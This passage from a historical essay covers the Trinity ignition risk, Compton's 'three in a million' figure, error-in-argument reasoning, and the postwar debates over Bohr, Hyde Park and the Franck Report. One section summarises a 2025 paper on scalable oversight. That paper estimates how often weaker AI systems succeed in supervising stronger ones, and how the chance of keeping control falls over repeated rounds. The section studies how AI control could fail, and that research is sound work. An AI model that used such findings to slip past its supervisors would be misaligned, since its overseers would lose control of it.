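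A further obstacle is Compton scattering, the discovery of which had won Compton a Nobel Prize. In a very large hot region, the X-rays hit electrons on their way out. The electrons are hotter, so they pass energy to the X-rays, and the air cools even faster. LA-602 concludes that this scattering would put out the reaction even if someone built a bomb big enough to start it.

The report also covers the hydrogen in water vapour, in case an explosion over the ocean raised a large cloud of steam. It finds that fusion between nitrogen and hydrogen nuclei could add little to the energy from nitrogen alone.

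The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe, because of the shock to the earth and the radioactive contamination. In their last sentence they wrote that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

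### The experiments, a few years late

The further work came in the early 1950s, when the United States was preparing to test hydrogen bombs. Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other and with oxygen and other medium-weight nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed, so the real safety factor was higher than 1.6.

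Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller analysis in 1979. They looked for the conditions under which an explosion could spread indefinitely through an atmosphere or an ocean, and found that the earth does not meet them. Igniting the ocean would require twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains, as well as a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the 50-megaton Soviet bomb.

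The conclusion of 1942 was therefore right by an enormous margin. But when the physicists went ahead in 1945, they had a strong theoretical argument and no measurements of the reaction that mattered most.

### Who decided

A few theorists raised and answered the question, and Compton was the most senior person they are known to have told. There seems to be no record of anyone raising it with Roosevelt or Truman. Ord credits the group with taking seriously a danger that other scientists might have laughed off. But he notes that secrecy prevented outside review, and that people building a weapon for their country in wartime had reason to want a reassuring answer. He doubts that one nation, let alone a few of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking had been thorough enough.

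Hitler heard about a similar danger. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was absolutely certain to stay under control, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Speer says that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star. The German worry was about runaway fission, and nobody seems to have followed it up with a calculation like Bethe's.

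Ord suggests two steps the Americans could have taken without breaking secrecy. They could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, including the argument that even a very small remaining chance of igniting the atmosphere was too much. They could also have asked a second group of physicists to study the problem separately and see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. Both steps would have taken few resources. However, nearly every Allied physicist who understood the subject was already working on the bomb, so a second group might have caught mistakes but would not have been disinterested.

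In March 1946, before the Navy's bomb tests at Bikini, Percy Bridgman of Harvard wrote to Bethe to object to the underwater explosion. Bridgman, whose work on high pressures won him a Nobel Prize later that year, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" was "exceedingly weak". He was more afraid that the public would find out how thin the argument was and turn against science altogether, since he did not really expect the sea to explode. His letter reached Groves and may have been one reason Los Alamos wrote LA-602 that summer.

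Taken literally, Bridgman's standard would forbid nearly everything, because nobody can show that an action has no chance of ending in disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, discusses a weaker rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The paper concedes that anyone could use this rule to block a project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Part of its answer is to consider who is raising the alarm. Teller's worry easily passes that test, because he was an expert who supported the project and could describe the mechanism.

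### Three in a million

A rule of this kind needs a threshold, and Compton is famous for having given one. It comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth proved to be more than about three in a million. Calculation then put the chance slightly lower, and the work continued.

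There are several reasons to doubt this:

- Buck was reporting a conversation about events more than a decade old, and she was not a physicist.
- Bethe said that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculation, or Konopinski's much better one, and that the matter was therefore still on Compton's mind years later.
- The known calculations do not produce a probability. LA-602 produces a ratio between two rates of energy flow, and nothing in it could come out at slightly under three in a million.
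- It would be a strange coincidence for the result to land just below the limit.

Perhaps Compton mentioned three in a million as an example of a risk small enough to accept, and Buck mistook it for a calculated result. That is a guess, but it would explain why the limit and the estimate are almost the same number.

The figure became widely known in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, used it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn that a bomb might still ignite the air and the sea. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The US Department of Energy asked Livermore to re-examine the danger, and the laboratory's director answered that extremely conservative calculations had ruled it out. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of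 Buck's figure, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times Buck's figure.

Even if Compton never set this limit, we can ask whether it would have been reasonable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that every day, and by that comparison the limit looks stricter than necessary. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it ignores that the risk also fell on countries that had no part in the war and nothing to gain from the test. If Compton meant his remark about Nazi slavery literally, it implies a much stricter standard than three in a million.

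### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's reply to Dudley raises a difficulty. He was right that physics either allows the air to burn or does not. But a person deciding whether to go ahead also has to consider that the physicists may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

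P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), and a finding that catastrophe is impossible means only that P(X | A) is zero. The second term covers the case in which the report is mistaken. When the reported risk is tiny, this term can be far larger than the first.

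The table shows their own example and two applications to Trinity. The 1 in 100 for Trinity comes from Ord, who thinks the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below that. The figures in the next column are illustrative.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
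| Example from Ord and colleagues | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in a million |
| Trinity, for a worried reader | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trinity, for a confident reader | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

In the first row, the true risk is about a thousand times the risk stated in the report. For the Trinity calculation, the worried reader gets a risk about three times Compton's supposed limit, and the confident reader gets a three-hundredth of that limit. They disagree only about how likely ignition would be if the argument failed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

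The chance of a flaw in the calculation is easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one paper in a hundred and one in a thousand would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the best ones do. They take this as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, since many are never worth retracting. Wartime nuclear physics was hardly more reliable. Frisch and Peierls got the critical mass wrong by a factor of more than seventy. In the same weeks that Teller raised his question, the Berkeley group thought that an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, which turned out to be very difficult. A similar mistake about the air would have been harmless, because it would have exaggerated the danger, but nobody could have known in advance that an error would go in that direction.

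When the estimated risk is one in a billion, nearly any mistake in the argument means that the danger is greater, because there is almost no room below the estimate. With ordinary risks, a mistake might just as well mean that the danger is smaller. Another objection is that the formula would rule out even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two dangers cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but the dangers do not cancel out for atomic bombs, because there was a plausible mechanism for disaster and only detonating a bomb could set it off.

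*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, applies the same idea to courts that rule on dangerous experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. A judge can ignore a chance that small, but not the chance that the physicist is mistaken, which must be vastly greater.

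### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues describe three ways an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in the first way, because he did not know that radioactivity keeps the earth warm. The theory behind the ignition calculation was fairly secure, because physicists understood the repulsion between charged nuclei very well. The model was weaker, because LA-602 depends on a complete list of the reactions that could matter.

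On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to react and treated lithium-7 as inert, so they had removed much of the lithium-7. In the explosion lithium-7 reacted as well, and according to Ord the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

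Scientists at the same laboratory made this modeling error even though they had nine more years of experience and a strong interest in getting the answer right. Ord is not sure the wartime scientists successfully managed the danger Teller had noticed, since such a serious error later occurred in a fairly similar calculation.

Suppose LA-602 had made an error as large as Castle Bravo's and overlooked a reaction that tripled the energy released in hot air. The safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to about 0.5, and air at 10 MeV would have gained energy faster than it lost it, so the comparison of rates would not have ruled out ignition. But the earth would still have been safe, because heating the air to that temperature would have taken a bomb more than a million times as powerful as Trinity. Trinity could have ignited the atmosphere only if the physicists had been wrong about both the rates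 and the size of bomb required. Ord and colleagues recommend having a second argument like this in case the first one fails.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602's list of reactions omits one in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite anything, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. LA-602 had missed a real effect on the whole planet's air, which was mild by luck, or at least not by foresight.

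Castle Bravo is still weak evidence about how often such calculations fail. It is famous because it was exceptional, and a fair estimate would need to count the tests that went as predicted. The failed prediction was also of an explosion's exact size, which is harder to predict than whether one quantity exceeds another. Ord's limit of one per cent seems sensible, but a single bad prediction cannot show whether the 1945 calculation met it.

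A closer parallel is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator on Long Island. Its safety case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth or the moon. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the earth's survival proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. They corrected for this and still found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

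### The Compton constant

Tegmark later used the Trinity story as a model for AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last author, proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives the version in which the figure is three in a hundred thousand. It takes from the story the practice of calculating the risk before going ahead.

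Engels and colleagues try to estimate the number by having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in simple games and measuring how often the supervision works. When the stronger system leads by 400 points on the Elo scale, which was invented for rating chess players, they estimate that supervision succeeds 9.4 per cent of the time in the hardest game for the supervisor and 51.7 per cent in the easiest. A supervisor who guessed in the easiest game would be right half the time. They acknowledge that these games are far simpler than real supervision, and hope that more realistic tests will produce a useful estimate.

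They also ask what happens if the danger recurs. If each round of supervision fails with probability *p* and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is ten per cent, that chance falls below one half after seven rounds. The atomic scientists faced a similar problem, since each larger bomb was in a way a new test of whether the air would ignite, but later measurements made the danger look smaller.

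The comparison with Trinity works less well for the probability itself. In 1942 the question concerned a fixed fact of nature, whereas the chance of losing control of an AI system also depends on how people build and supervise it. Experts also disagree much more about AI. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a negligible one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Bethe persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer with one calculation because all three accepted the same physics and knew what would count as an answer.

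Amodei's figure is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. At that level, a hidden flaw in the safety argument hardly changes the decision, since adding one chance in a million to ten per cent makes no practical difference. The argument-error formula matters for someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is close to zero. The reasoning behind that estimate would need to be very reliable before anyone could treat the risk as smaller than Compton's three in a million.

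## Bohr's attempt to reach an agreement before the bomb existed

Niels Bohr was worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. Physicists could not settle this problem by calculation, as they could the question of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 1939 Bohr had doubted that anyone would soon build a bomb, but after escaping from Denmark in autumn 1943 he visited the American laboratories and saw that the Americans probably would. He spent much of 1944 trying to get Churchill and Roosevelt to talk to Stalin about the bomb before it was built.

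### The case for telling Stalin early

Bohr set out his views most fully in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Other countries will learn to build the bomb before long, whatever the United States keeps secret.
2. Unless the powers agree on control, the Soviet Union will try to catch up and an arms race will follow.
3. Trust is easiest to establish before the weapon exists.
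4. Britain and the United States should therefore tell the Soviet Union about the project early and offer to work out control together.

Bohr had good reason for the first premise, since the basic physics had been in print since 1939. According to The New York Review of Books, he expected that building a bomb, which took an immense enterprise in 1943, would be much easier for a nation in 1953 or 1963, but he somewhat overestimated how easy it would become.

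Bohr based the second premise on what he knew of the Soviet Union, where he had close friends among the physicists. He was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace. He had also heard about hydrogen bombs, which would increase the danger. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he wrote that any advantage from having the bomb first would be temporary, and that without an agreement "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it.

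The third premise, that the timing mattered, is the least obvious. In his 1950 open letter to the United Nations, Bohr recalled thinking that early consultation between the wartime allies might contribute decisively to mutual confidence. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy, and nobody had a bomb to threaten anyone with. Stalin could have taken news of the project as a sign of good faith then, but it would sound like a threat once the bomb existed.

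Bohr was vague about what should happen after Stalin had been told. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, summarise his proposals as a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". They note that he gave no details about verification, stages, raw materials or existing plants and weapons. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets that the project existed and start negotiating. Ord goes further than this when he describes the plan as bringing them in as partners in developing the bomb.

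### What Britain and the United States had promised each other

By the time Bohr reached Britain, neither government was free to tell Stalin on its own. On 19 August 1943, in Quebec, Churchill and Roosevelt had signed an agreement on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for atomic energy. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* contains these promises:

- Neither country would use the weapon against the other.
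- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent.
- The American president would decide what share Britain got of any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.

Churchill had worked hard for this. The two leaders had earlier agreed to share information freely but had not put it in writing, so the Americans running the project could be ignorant of the policy or pretend to be (International Churchill Society, 2013). Churchill spent much of 1943 complaining that they were withholding information from Britain. The fourth promise shows how much he was willing to give up to get Britain back into the project.

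Churchill already had the Soviet Union in mind. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* quotes him telling Bush that unless Britain and the United States worked together, "Germany or Russia might win the race" for a weapon they could use for blackmail. He wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then keep the peace. Bohr would ask him to open that monopoly to negotiation less than a year after Churchill had secured Britain's place in it.

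### Two meetings

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, with Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, also present. (Cherwell was Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist to whom Szilard had described his secrecy scheme in 1935.) The meeting lasted about half an hour and went badly. Bohr spoke softly and was slow to reach a point, and by the usual account he never got to his main one. When he asked whether he might write, Churchill is supposed to have answered that he would be honoured, provided the letter was not about politics. The *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), sent six days later, describes the scale of the American project and how well the British and American scientists were getting on, and ends with a warning about what the weapon would do to relations between countries.

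Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew them both. Frankfurter passed on an encouraging message from the President early in 1944, and on 26 August Bohr and Roosevelt had a friendly meeting at the White House. Bohr's son Aage, who worked as his assistant, later wrote that Roosevelt had agreed that someone must approach the Soviet Union and had promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

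Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt of the idea before Churchill blocked it, but Roosevelt gave his own officials a rather different impression. On 22 September he called in Bush, whose record of the meeting, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), is one of the best sources for the affair. Roosevelt said that he had seen Bohr briefly and listened to him. He was now very disturbed about security, and wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr, how much Bohr had learned, and how Justice Frankfurter came to know anything about the subject. He had apparently told Frankfurter that he did not know what he was talking about.

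Roosevelt often let visitors leave believing that he agreed with them, and perhaps he did so with Bohr. Or he may have meant what he said in August and changed his mind after talking to Churchill. The records don't show which, but by the time he questioned Bush, he had already signed a paper rejecting Bohr's proposal.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

In September 1944, after a second conference in Quebec, Churchill stayed for two days at Roosevelt's family home in Hyde Park, New York. Much of the visit was social, and Roosevelt kept no minutes of his private talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The editors of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published record of its diplomacy, found no memoranda of the atomic talks at Quebec either. A short aide-mémoire, a written record of a conversation, survives from Hyde Park with both men's initials.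 It is dated 18 September, but Churchill's secretary wrote in the margin that the day was really the 19th.

Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* gives all three clauses of the agreement. In the first, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement on control. The matter was to remain of "the utmost secrecy", and when a bomb was available, they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against the Japanese. In the second, they agreed that full collaboration between Britain and the United States should continue after Japan's defeat. The third required officials to enquire into Bohr's activities and ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

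Bohr had proposed telling the Soviet government, but in the first clause Churchill and Roosevelt rejected a much broader proposal. Either they had misunderstood him or they didn't care about the difference.

There was very little evidence for the suspicion. Bohr had declined an invitation to visit the Soviet Union. Churchill nevertheless wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see how close he was to a very serious crime. Cherwell and Bush both vouched for Bohr at the White House. The next day Bush discussed the matter with Groves, who was strict about security. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported that they both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work.

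### Bush and Conant reach a similar conclusion

Bush had his own reasons for leaving the White House unhappy. Roosevelt had talked about sharing everything with Britain after the war, "jointly or not at all", and keeping the British Empire strong. Bush thought that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, might lead to serious trouble with Russia, but he could not say so in front of Cherwell. He said only that science would be open after the war and that he hoped the Russians would take part.

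Three days later Bush told Stimson what he really thought. In his memorandum of 25 September he wrote that Roosevelt evidently believed he and Churchill could keep the subject to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush feared this would drive Russia to make extraordinary efforts in secret and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. Stimson largely agreed but was very pessimistic about getting Roosevelt to pay attention long enough to think it through. Bush offered to write something short with Conant that might at least make the President pause.

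Bush and Conant finished their memorandum on 30 September. Gosling reports that they told Stimson the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. They warned that hydrogen bombs might follow and that no country could monopolize the raw materials. They proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international body, whose inspectors would have access to laboratories, factories and military facilities everywhere. Countries could withhold manufacturing and military details. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting monopoly.

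Their forecast was very good. The American monopoly lasted four years and one month from the Trinity test. Groves, who had seen more of the industrial work than anyone, thought the Soviets would need twenty years.

Bush and Conant agreed with Bohr's first two premises and were more specific about them than he was, but they disagreed with him about timing. Bush had told Roosevelt that almost everything should be disclosed when the war ended or when someone used the bomb. Bohr wanted to tell Stalin before either happened, and hardly anyone inside the American government seems to have argued for that in 1944.

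### How few people could discuss it

Nobody forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt, and secrecy kept information about postwar policy even from people who were supposed to be making it.

| Person | What he was missing |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt | The Bush–Conant memorandum |
| Bush | The aide-mémoire, and an accurate account of Bohr's proposal |
| Stimson | An authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire after Roosevelt's death |
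| Truman | The aide-mémoire, when he took office |

As the second row shows, Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and America keep control after the war. The last point is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written in July. Bush was one of the few officials who might have supported Bohr's proposal, but he had heard a garbled version of it. Days later, he wrote down much of the same reasoning himself.

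A note on the British copy of the aide-mémoire records that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received another copy to hand to Cherwell, so the Department of Energy is not quite right that Roosevelt showed it to none of his advisers. If Leahy had delivered that copy by 22 September, Cherwell had the signed document by the time of the White House meeting, while Bush didn't know it existed. After Roosevelt died, Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill explained that a trusted officer had flown it out. When the State Department later printed this copy in *Foreign Relations*, its editors replaced the clause about Bohr with a row of dots.

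People outside this small group came under suspicion if they wanted to discuss the subject. Bush told Roosevelt that Frankfurter had probably heard about the bomb from one of a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists, who had also managed to see Mrs Roosevelt. He was pleased to report that there was no recent sign of such people promoting their ideas outside the project. Congress could not debate the subject because only a few selected members knew about it. Newspapers could not discuss it either, and neither could specialists on the Soviet Union, who might have had useful opinions about Stalin.

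### Truman and Stalin at Potsdam

In June 1945 Stimson's Interim Committee recommended telling the Soviets that the weapon existed and that the United States expected to use it on Japan. The committee said Truman might also suggest later talks on making it "an aid to peace". A joint British and American committee created by the Quebec Agreement discussed the wording on 4 July. According to the minutes signed by Bundy and Makins, Truman might say that success was not certain, but that if the bomb worked, the powers would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for more, Truman could say that he was not prepared to go further at present.

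The three leaders met at Potsdam, outside Berlin, from 17 July, the day after Trinity. Stimson had been more sympathetic than most to international control, but became less so after seeing the Soviets at first hand. He wrote to Truman that no control organisation could work if it depended on an autocratic state with a secret police, and that the United States should consider how to use its monopoly to change that state.

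On 24 July, after a session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman did not say that the weapon was atomic, and he left out the suggestion of future talks. He did not know that Stalin had learned of the project from spies years earlier. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima thirteen days after this conversation.

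Truman's disclosure to Stalin contained almost nothing of what Bohr had wanted. Truman told Stalin nothing he didn't already know, and Stalin learned mainly that his ally still preferred not to tell him about the bomb.

### Could an early approach have worked?

Ord thinks that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had relatively little downside, since Soviet spies already had access to the most advanced American secrets. This is mostly persuasive, but the Soviet programme was still very small in 1943 and 1944, and Stalin greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. If Roosevelt had told him in 1944 that the Americans expected the bomb to work, Stalin might have given this more weight than his spies' reports and expanded the programme sooner. Churchill and Roosevelt also could not assume that the secret had already leaked.

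Britain also stood to lose from an agreement. Most accounts attribute Churchill's refusal to his distrust of the Soviet Union. But Britain was also running out of money, and it had a written promise of partnership in the most powerful weapon ever made. Any international agreement would have meant sharing that partnership with everybody.

David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb would have changed Soviet policy, because Stalin would still have wanted one of his own. That seems right, and it is the strongest reason to think Bohr would have failed. The openness Bohr wanted meant foreigners inspecting Soviet laboratories and factories, and Stimson's objection at Potsdam was already a good one in 1944.

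The third premise also has a problem. Nobody has yet been frightened by a weapon that doesn't exist, even if trust may be easiest to build at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical plans for international control won wide support in 1945 and 1946 partly because people had seen what the bomb did to cities. In 1944 Bohr was asking for comparable concessions over a device that might not have worked. Fear and mistrust both grew after Hiroshima, so the best moment for an agreement is far from obvious.

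Sherwin, whose *A World Destroyed* (1975) gives Bohr a central place, is more critical of Roosevelt. He argues that Roosevelt knew there was an alternative and still sided with Churchill's policy of monopoly. That criticism holds even if Stalin would have refused an agreement. Approaching him could have been worthwhile even if it failed to prevent the Soviet bomb, because his reply would have been informative and the Americans would not have been caught hiding the project from an ally who knew about it. These benefits are modest, and they are about as much as the evidence supports.

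Even with Roosevelt's full support, Bohr would have had less than eleven months between their meeting and Trinity. His proposal lacked details about inspection and stages, which would have mattered a great deal in so short a time. But those details could be worked out. In January 1946, after the subject had become public, the State Department set up a committee to study international control, with Oppenheimer among its consultants. The committee had a detailed plan by March.

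## The Franck Report and the decision to use the bomb

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese after "mature consideration". The American government assigned no one to consider it until May 1945, when Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy until a permanent body could take over. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the committee met eight times, beginning on 9 May. By then, about 97 per cent of the time between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test had passed, and just under ten weeks remained.

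The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, first met in late April to choose targets, before anyone had formally considered whether to bomb a city. Burr notes that the committee was already discussing Hiroshima as the largest target that American bombers had neither hit nor put on their priority list.

By mid-July, people inside the government and the project had put four options on paper:

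| Option | Who favoured it |
|---|---|
| Bomb a city without warning | The Interim Committee, its panel of scientific advisers, and Groves |
| Bomb a city only after a warning | Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy; the signers of Szilard's July petition, who wanted Japan to hear detailed surrender terms first |
| Demonstrate the bomb to observers on empty ground | James Franck's committee in Chicago, if international control looked achievable |
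| Not use the bomb in this war | Franck's committee, if international control looked hopeless; Szilard, in the first draft of his petition |

George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, is hard to place in the table. On 29 May he told John McCloy, an assistant to Stimson, that the first target might be purely military, such as a naval base, and warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow careless use. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) describes Marshall as the only high official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities were recorded before Hiroshima.

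### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Szilard had once wanted the United States to use the bomb. According to the Department of Energy, he wrote to Bush in January 1944 that unless atomic weapons were used in the present war, the public would not understand their power or accept the sacrifices that peace required. By March 1945 Germany was collapsing and he had changed his mind. That month he wrote a long memorandum arguing that the danger of atomic attack made it essential for the United States to seek international control. Einstein again wrote him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him.

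Szilard then found old associates of Truman in Kansas City who could get him a White House appointment. Truman would not see him and sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State and represented the President on the Interim Committee. In late May Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey visited Byrnes at his home in South Carolina. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly.

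Byrnes disliked both Szilard and his proposal. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes his recollection that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. He refused to pass the memorandum on to Truman. A better impression might not have helped Szilard much, because the two men wanted nearly opposite things. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Byrnes saw the bomb as a way to satisfy Congress and intimidate Stalin. Szilard was asking him to give up both benefits to avoid an arms race that Byrnes thought the bomb would help America win, or at least manage.

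### A lunch in Washington

On 31 May the Interim Committee, chaired by Stimson, discussed the use of the bomb. Its Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton attended. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender, and the group discussed this over lunch. According to Gosling, the objections were that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock.

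Instead the committee chose what it called a dual target, a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", to produce the "greatest psychological effect". Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein judged this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The factory made the target sound military, but the bomb was certain to kill families living around it.

On 1 June the committee heard from industrialists who had built the plants, and became more confident that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. On 6 June Stimson told Truman what the committee had recommended. He also admitted to doubts about bombing whole cities, because it was damaging America's reputation and might leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb. These two worries conflict, and Stimson does not seem to have tried to reconcile them.

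### The reasoning of the Franck Report

Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the committee's findings on 2 June. As Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out, Chicago's scientists had more time to reflect than their colleagues elsewhere, because they had already shown that a chain reaction worked and the main effort had moved to other sites. Some had been discussing the bomb's future since 1944. Seven of them now formed a committee under Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose team had first isolated plutonium. Eugene Rabinowitch, another chemist, wrote most of the text and later said that its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan was due to Franck and Szilard.

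Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by arguing that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps despite attempts to hide them. In peacetime, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and work on related problems. Monopolizing uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had some large deposits.

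The Franck Report argued that a faster arms programme could not make America safe. America's industrial strength would give it more and better bombs than anyone else, but a country that feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first. An attacker could even hide bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

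Franck and colleagues also saw no technical defence. Apart from an agreement, the only protection they could think of was to break up the country's cities and disperse its people and industry. They estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, and they thought one could easily pick a hundred areas of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the nation. Dispersal would have to continue until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. (They gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure, but the argument works just as well with three million.) They knew that dispersal on this scale was extreme and included it to show what the country would face without an agreement.

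The Franck Report was optimistic about an international agreement to prevent atomic war. It argued that every country had reason to fear such a war, so only a lack of trust could stand in the way. How the world first learned of the bomb was therefore very important. If the United States prepared the bomb in secret and used it without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American promise to abolish it. The report compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that the American public opposed using gas even to shorten the war.

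Army censors later cut several of these passages. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that many of the cuts had no technical justification. Two years after publishing the piece, Wellerstein deciphered a sentence that someone had typed over and inked out. In it, the scientists feared that early, unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany", though he was not quite sure of the word "nascent". The comparison must have been painful to write, since Franck and several of his colleagues had joined the project to stop Germany.

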